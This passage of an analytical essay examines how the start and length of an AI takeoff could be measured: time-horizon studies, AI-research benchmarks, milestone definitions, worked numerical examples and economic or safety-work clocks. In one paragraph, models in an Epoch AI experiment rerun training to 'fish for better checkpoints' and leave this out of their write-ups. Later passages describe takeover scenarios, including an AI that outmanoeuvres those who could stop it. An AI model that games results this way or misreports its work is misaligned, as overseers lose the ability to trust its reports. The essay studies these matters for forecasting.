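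Comparing AI with people who already know the code would give a much shorter horizon. In its original study, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that takes a newcomer twelve hours might therefore take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. If the horizon doubles every three months, AI would reach a given horizon 7 to 12 months later when measured against maintainers than when measured against newcomers.

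Critics also object that more skilled baseliners did the longer tasks. Suppose AI's horizon goes from one hour to eight in a year, but the people who did the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks, so measured against that group, AI's horizon doubled four times instead of three. If the criticism is right, METR's figures understate how fast AI is improving against a fixed human baseline, and AI reached the level of the less skilled group earlier than the figures suggest.

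Measurements of the newest models can also be unreliable. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated some of the model's runs. R&D World reports that discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust. The top of that range is almost ten doublings above the bottom, so if the horizon doubles every three months, a takeoff start date defined by a time horizon could be uncertain by more than two years.

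The measure is also hard to extend beyond software. On the RLI, AI was no less likely to pass projects that had taken people longer, so there is no project length at which its success rate falls to half. A model that finishes hours of coding in minutes can fail at music transcription that takes a professional little time. Epoch AI notes that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, so a five-hour horizon would shrink to a few minutes.

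### Can AI invent a training method?

AI research needs tests of its own, because a model can write excellent code without having any useful ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it hadn't seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to do the whole project, from thinking of ideas to running the experiments and analysing the results.

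Judged generously, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. But its method slowed training, and over a similar training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A company that relied on such write-ups could think AI had crossed a research baseline when it hadn't.

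This doesn't prove that AI is worse than a median researcher. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most research ideas don't work. A typical researcher with one attempt and the same budget might well have failed too. The test is also hard to repeat. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol, but it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and partly rebuilt the method. Each new generation of models therefore has to be tested on a newer paper, which may be easier or harder to match.

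*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers more kinds of research, with 45 tasks that include choosing training data and designing model architectures. An agent starts with a method that works and has up to 12 hours on a high-end chip to improve it. Its score is the percentage of the gap it closes between the original result and a theoretical best, such as 100% accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, averages 29.7%, but no model averages more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

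Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. But the theoretical best may be impossible to reach, and the benchmark has no human scores for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the best researchers if they would score 35% with the same time and chips, but far behind if they would score 80%. We can use the benchmark to date progress from one model to the next, but we need human scores to tell when a model crosses a human baseline.

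People inside the companies have used looser standards. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is more sceptical. It draws its conclusion from two case studies and argues that most tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. Both views could be right, since an intern doesn't have to run an open-ended project. They are also compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because AI can speed up researchers long before it can replace them.

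### Why nobody may notice adequacy

Cotra's adequacy, the point at which AIs could make at least some progress without people, is probably the hardest of her milestones to observe. Suppose that AIs that had just reached adequacy in AI research would advance it alone at 1% of the current pace. If a company sent its researchers home to test for adequacy, the AIs would take more than eight years to do a normal month's work, so after a few weeks the result would look much like no progress at all.

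No company would hand its research to AIs that were only just able to do it alone. By the time a company has a commercial reason to let them, they may have been able to for years. It could test them earlier on a small side project, but success there wouldn't show whether they could keep a whole research programme going after using up the ideas people left them.

Parity is hard to observe for a different reason. It compares how much a company would lose without its AIs with how much it would lose without its people. An outage of the AI systems shows part of the first loss, and a company-wide holiday shows part of the second. But short absences are misleading, because researchers can read papers during a day without AI, and AIs can spend a week following instructions that people left for them.

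### Indicators inside AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies, governments or outside groups could track. One is a controlled trial that gives the same research tasks to people alone, AIs alone and mixed teams. Comparing the groups matches Cotra's milestones closely. If the AIs alone make any progress, they are adequate for those tasks. If they do better than people without AI, they have reached parity, and if they do better than the mixed teams, they have reached supremacy. But a trial that lasts days can't show what would happen over years, and the result depends on how skilled the people are.

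Other proposals use records that companies have or could easily collect:

| Indicator | What it could help date | Why the date could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time, from tracking software | When people stop writing code, which is close to AC | People may spend more time checking because AI makes more mistakes |
| Number of researchers | When AI replaces research staff | A company may keep its staff or hire for new projects |
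| How the company divides its computing power | When AI agents become a large part of the research workforce | Heavy use doesn't prove that research is going faster |
| Capital share, meaning computing costs as a share of all AI R&D spending | When spending moves from people to machines | The share also rises when chips get dearer or training runs get bigger |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | When the company trusts AI with a decision | The company may trust AI too early or too late |

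The capital share may be of little use at the largest companies. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, its capital share is already 95%. Replacing half the researchers, with no change in computing costs, would raise it to 97.6%. An ordinary change in chip prices or the size of training runs could hide an increase that small.

The use of computing power can change much more visibly. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The way OpenAI works therefore changed a great deal in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress on their own.

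If the clock starts when AI can do most AI research tasks, telling whether it has started requires a list of those tasks. O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations, describes research jobs too vaguely to help much. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, in six categories. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

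If Epoch AI updated the ratings regularly, it would be easy to find the date when half the tasks reached 5. But the ratings are subjective, and half the tasks could be a tenth of the work or nine-tenths of it. The list may also go out of date, because AIs might not need to do some things people do, such as writing memos to colleagues. The list would work best alongside time records, which could show how much each task matters.

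### Which starts could have a date

A start defined by a fixed test can be dated soon after a model comes out. One example is passing half of the RLI's projects, if people do the grading and the rules for tools and budgets stay the same. An employer can also date when it hands a single task to AI. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. These dates are precise, but each test or task covers only a small part of what "human level" is supposed to mean.

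Observers will probably be able to date most of the broader starting points only afterwards, and only to within a range. These include AI that matches the median professional across many occupations, AI that can do most tasks, AC, SAR and research parity. AI companies may recognise AC, SAR and research parity months before anyone outside does. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of figures such as computing use and capital share. This would shorten the delay for governments, but not necessarily for the public.

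We may never be able to date the day AI first became adequate. The same may be true of parity on every task, because testers can search for tasks where humans still do better but cannot be sure they have found them all. The median adult with a mathematician's training is no easier to use as a baseline, since nobody is going to train a representative sample of adults for years to find out how good they would be. A civilisation baseline has the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can set all of humanity to work on one test and record the score.

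## How much the choice of start changes the measured interval

Even if observers could date every baseline exactly, they could still report very different lengths for the same takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's skill rises in equal steps. AI matches the ordinary worker at step 0 and the top expert at step 3, reaches research parity at step 5 and becomes superintelligent at step 9. Each of the first three steps takes a year. After that, AI does enough of the research to speed it up, and each step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before.

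In this example, AI reaches research parity after it matches the top expert, because the first expert-level AI is too expensive to run in large numbers. It starts at 30 times the cost of a human expert and its price falls tenfold a year, so it costs the same as the human after about 1.5 years.

| Starting point | Years remaining | Takeoff interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | 3 + 2.06 | 5.1 years |
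| Top expert | 0.70 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 + 0.17 + 0.12 | 2.1 years |
| Research parity | 0.34 + 0.24 + 0.17 + 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| Top expert at a human's price | 2.06 − 1.48 | 0.6 years |

The longest interval is almost nine times the shortest, even though superintelligence arrives on the same day in every row. Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple a forecaster's median. The effect on a takeoff interval can be even larger.

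As the start moves later, the measured interval also shrinks faster than the number of steps left. At research parity, AI has covered 56% of the steps from the ordinary worker to superintelligence, but 83% of the time has passed.

### With more or less acceleration

The figure of 0.7 is a guess, and the intervals depend heavily on it:

| Each later step takes | From the ordinary worker | From the top expert | From research parity | Longest ÷ shortest |
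|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times as long as the last | 4.0 years | 1.0 years | 0.2 years | 17 |
| 0.7 times | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 5.8 |
| 0.9 times | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 |
| The same time | 9 years | 6 years | 4 years | 2.3 |
| 1.2 times | 14.9 years | 11.9 years | 9.3 years | 1.6 |

The choice of start changes the measured interval by a smaller proportion when progress accelerates less. The difference in years is about the same in every row, with the ordinary-worker clock starting 3.8 to 5.6 years before the research-parity clock.

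The choice of baseline therefore changes whether a takeoff counts as fast only for people who expect a lot of acceleration. Suppose "fast" means less than two years. If each step takes half as long as the last, the takeoff is slow when measured from the ordinary worker and fast when measured from either of the other two starts. If each step takes at least 0.9 times as long as the last, it is slow from all three.

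Moving the end of the interval can matter much less than moving the start. If each step kept taking the same 0.7 times as long as the one before, all the steps beyond the ninth would add only 0.27 years in total. Physical limits would eventually stop the pattern, but defining superintelligence as twelve steps instead of nine would still barely change the interval. With no acceleration, those three extra steps would add three years.

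### When high prices delay the acceleration

Subtracting 1.5 years for cost parity assumes that AI speeds up research just as much while it is expensive. It may not, because a company that can afford only a few artificial experts won't get much more research done.

Suppose instead that progress continues at one step a year until expert-level AI reaches cost parity, and only then starts to accelerate. AI is about halfway from step 4 to step 5 at that point. Superintelligence then arrives 3.3 years after AI first matches the top expert, instead of 2.1, and 1.9 years after cost parity, instead of 0.6.

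The cost condition still shortens the top-expert interval by 1.5 years, but both intervals are now 1.3 years longer. A forecaster who subtracted the time AI needs to become cheap from a published takeoff forecast could therefore badly underestimate the time remaining. The truth probably lies between the two versions, since even expensive AI can help with the few research problems that matter most.

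### Two worlds that change places

The choice of start can also change which of two takeoffs is faster. Consider two more invented worlds:

| | Ordinary worker to top expert | Top expert to superintelligence | Whole interval from the ordinary worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 years | 0.5 years | 5.5 years |
| World B | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

Takeoff is slower in World A than in World B if the clock starts at the ordinary worker, but faster if it starts at the top expert. Which world has the faster takeoff therefore depends on the chosen start.

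A small change of baseline can reverse which world has the longer takeoff. Suppose the top expert is at the 99.9th percentile of a profession and AI moves through the human range at a steady pace, measured in standard deviations. From the 90th percentile, which LEAP uses, takeoff lasts 3.4 years in world A and 2.6 in world B. From the 98th percentile, it lasts 2.2 years in A and 2.3 in B. Two surveys that both asked about "expert-level AI" could therefore rank the worlds differently if they defined "expert-level" by different percentiles.

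Two forecasters who both expect world A can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be fast. Forecasters can also predict the same length of takeoff while expecting different events. For example, one who expects world B and starts the clock at the top expert predicts a two-year takeoff. Another who starts it at the ordinary worker and expects superintelligence two years later predicts the same length, but expects much less time with expert-level AI.

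A real forecast can also be called either slow or fast. Davidson's gives a takeoff of three to four years or less than one, depending on the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* admits that its writer had called this sort of forecast a slow takeoff, then compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but not gentle.

"Slow" takeoff often means "smooth" takeoff. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that this usage has made people waste a lot of time arguing past each other, and fears that policymakers will hear "slow" and think they have more time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because AI helps with AI research from early on instead of only near the end.

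In the nine-step example, AI gets from the ordinary worker to superintelligence in 3.2 years instead of 5.1 if it begins to help immediately, so that every step after the first takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The acceleration is more gradual and the takeoff is shorter. Raemon's suggested replacements, "smooth" and "sharp", would help separate the shape of the curve from its length, but people would still have to say where they start measuring the length.

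### Measuring the economy instead

Some people think takeoff should be measured without human baselines. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. It requires only output figures, not a definition of an ordinary worker or a top expert, so AI Impacts could apply a general version of it to estimates of past world output.

But human output still affects when the economy doubles. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* imagines that AI can do anything people can do, so total output is AI's output plus people's, and that AI's output triples every year. If people's output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces as much as all of humanity and ends when it produces three times as much. That starting point is a collective human baseline, and its level depends on the growth rate. If AI's output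 quadruples every year, the doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do.

A small change in assumptions can also switch this economy's takeoff from fast to slow. Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before the one-year doubling. That is just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If people's own output also grows by 3% a year, total output more than doubles in those four years, and the takeoff counts as slow.

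In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposes measuring how long autonomous AI takes to go from 10% of the world economy to 90%. In the economy where AI's output triples every year and people's output stays constant, this takes exactly four years, because AI's output has to grow from a ninth of people's output to nine times as much.

Baumann would also consider measuring the transition in "economic time", which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing. The world economy currently doubles about every 20 years. In these four years it grows ninefold, or 3.2 doublings, so the transition lasts 63 years of economic time. "Political time" would adjust for the pace of social change, but would be much harder to measure. Baumann finds it plausible that a takeoff will be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time. Economic time might be the better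 guide for companies that can use AI to make decisions faster, but calendar time is the right measure for a parliament that still needs two years to pass a law.

Because AI's abilities are so uneven, Baumann thinks AI that is human-level at everything marks the end of the transition instead of the beginning. Yet a human baseline is hard to avoid entirely. Baumann says human-level AI could be defined as AI that contributes 50% of the economy, though this would be an unusual use of the term. Where AI and people do the same work, this definition still compares them, because 50% is the point at which AI's output equals people's. It avoids the comparison only to the extent that AI gains its share by doing new work that people couldn't do, or couldn't do profitably.

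The economist Robin Hanson goes further in dropping human baselines. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a forecast that sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy will enter a transition lasting roughly a decade. The economy would double every fifteen years before the transition and may double every few months or faster after it. The transition starts when growth breaks from its earlier trend, regardless of how well any machine compares with any person.

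Both the cause Hanson expects for the growth and his way of tracking progress towards it still involve a comparison with humans. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that he has in mind whole brain emulation, which is software that copies a human brain. A faithful copy would be at human level from the day it first ran. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he suggested tracking the automation of US jobs as a rough measure of AI progress. This measure compares machines with workers job by job.

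### What economic measures can miss

Economic measures can also react late. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth in the US economy. In June 2026 it found no decisive evidence of takeoff. Seven indicators, including growth in output and productivity, were neutral, three gave mild evidence, and two gave strong evidence. The two strong indicators, one of which was the share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers, had been rising for years, so AI needn't be the cause.

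An economic clock had therefore not clearly started by the summer, although METR estimated that autumn that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Both can be true because faster research at one company can take years to affect national output. The capital share is also a comparison with humans, since it reaches 100% only when companies no longer pay people to produce anything.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the delay could be dangerous. It focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and says there is a good chance this will come before economic growth speeds up. It makes a comparison with European colonialism, in which European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output didn't really take off until about 1850.

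The essay gives two scenarios in which its own idea of a slow takeoff and Christiano's test disagree:

- A government gathers the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run. It soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might stop it. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's test calls this slow.
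- Weaker AI becomes very profitable and alarms people for years before anything dangerous exists, but new technology takes a long time to spread. When growth finally responds, it jumps from 3% a year to 300%. Christiano's test calls this fast, although people had plenty of warning.

Dropping the human baseline doesn't remove the question of cost. If costs fall tenfold each year, as assumed above, the $10,000-an-hour AI would take two years to match a worker paid $100 an hour. Starting the clock when AI can do the work at any cost would start it before the danger, but waiting until AI costs no more than a human might start it after the danger.

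Yudkowsky gives the most extreme case. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so nobody would ever see output growing at 3,000% a year. If the AI's consumption of the solar system over the following days counts as a one-year doubling, he is happy to predict that no four-year doubling will come first. The takeoff would then correctly count as fast under Christiano's test, but only after everyone was dead. Even if this scenario is very unlikely, a measure based on output can't provide advance warning of a danger that doesn't first affect output.

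Cotra prefers to measure AI's effect on the physical world. On Planned Obsolescence, she suggests counting how many years' worth of progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year, using their average pace over the past 20 years as the baseline. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself for some months with little visible effect on physical technology, then produce centuries' worth of progress in months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on, but they still expect an unrecognisable world within a few years. Many sceptics expect hardly any acceleration.

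This measure makes visible disagreements that the word "AGI" obscures, and it depends much less on opinions about how clever a system is. It still relies on human baselines. Its unit is a year of progress at the human-driven pace, and Cotra's comparison of the three views starts when AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. Starting when AI can do half of that work would change the apparent speed of takeoff again.

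### Counting safety work instead of years

If the length of a takeoff matters because it gives people time to prepare, one could measure the preparation directly. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes replacing calendar time with the amount of useful work on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) that people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If automation made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, they could do almost two years of today's work in a week, and a takeoff of a few months might leave plenty of time.

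In the nine-step example, suppose AI speeds up safety research exactly as much as it speeds up AI progress. Each step then allows a year's worth of safety work at the original pace, however short the step is. The takeoff allows nine years of work if the clock starts at the ordinary worker, six if it starts at the top expert and four if it starts at research parity. The longest figure is 2.3 times the shortest, compared with 5.8 times in calendar time. If AI doesn't speed up safety research at all, the takeoff allows only as much work as fits in the calendar time, which is 5.1, 2.1 and 0.9 years.

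Some years may also be worth more than others. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers the argument that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Later parts of a takeoff could likewise be more valuable than earlier parts. In that case world B, with two years of expert-level AI, might be safer than world A, which has only six months. If a year of research on expert-level AI is worth *w* years of research on weaker AI, world A allows the equivalent of 5 + 0.5*w* years of research on weaker AI, and world B allows 1 + 2*w*. World B allows more whenever *w* is above about 2.7, even though its takeoff is two and a half years shorter.

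The proposal correctly treats the interval as time for people to work, but it would be very difficult to use. Its example measures are the number of AI safety papers and the total value of what people produce during the interval, and it describes both as merely anecdotal. A commenter on the post adds that people can greatly increase their output in a crisis, as they did in the Second World War, so nobody can predict how much work a given interval will contain. Nobody knows how much work alignment needs either, so we couldn't tell whether six years' worth would be enough.

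It also depends on a human baseline, because the count begins at human-level AI and someone has to decide whether that means the ordinary worker or the top expert. In the example, that choice makes a difference of three years of safety work.

### Whether human level marks anything that matters

A more basic criticism is that matching people has no strategic importance in itself. AI could match the ordinary worker without endangering anyone, and it could become dangerous while still worse than people at many things. Some critics would start the clock when AI can do the technical work of an average engineer in at least one messy scientific field, and stop it when an AI is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a rival.

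The suggested start is another human baseline, with an average engineer instead of an average worker and very low coverage. It may well be a better baseline, since engineers can help build the next AI, but it raises the same questions about which engineers and at what cost. The suggested end avoids direct comparison with an individual, but whether an AI can stop every rival depends on how strong the rivals are. An AI that could do so one year might be unable to the next because its rivals had improved.

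Kokotajlo and Lifland's coding and research milestones are also human baselines, but they chose them for strategic reasons. The criticism is therefore much stronger against a clock that starts at the median adult than against one that starts at research parity.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* proposes describing the period before the point of no return instead of measuring the length of takeoff. It calls takeoff slow to the extent that, during this period, small failures give warning of larger ones, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects are in the lead, and the world is already changing in strange and important ways. These conditions may well matter more than the number of months. But neither they nor the point of no return has a precise test, so two people could agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff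 was slow. For example, the essay says that the eventual dominance of Western powers was uncertain in perhaps the year 1000 and fairly clear by 1700, so the point of no return could have come at any time in those seven centuries.

A human baseline can be useful even if nothing important happens when AI crosses it, as long as AI crosses it early enough before something that does matter. Suppose people lose control at step 4 of the nine-step example. The ordinary-worker clock gives 3.7 years of warning, and the top-expert clock gives about eight months. The research-parity clock starts six months too late, but it measures the final acceleration better than the other two.
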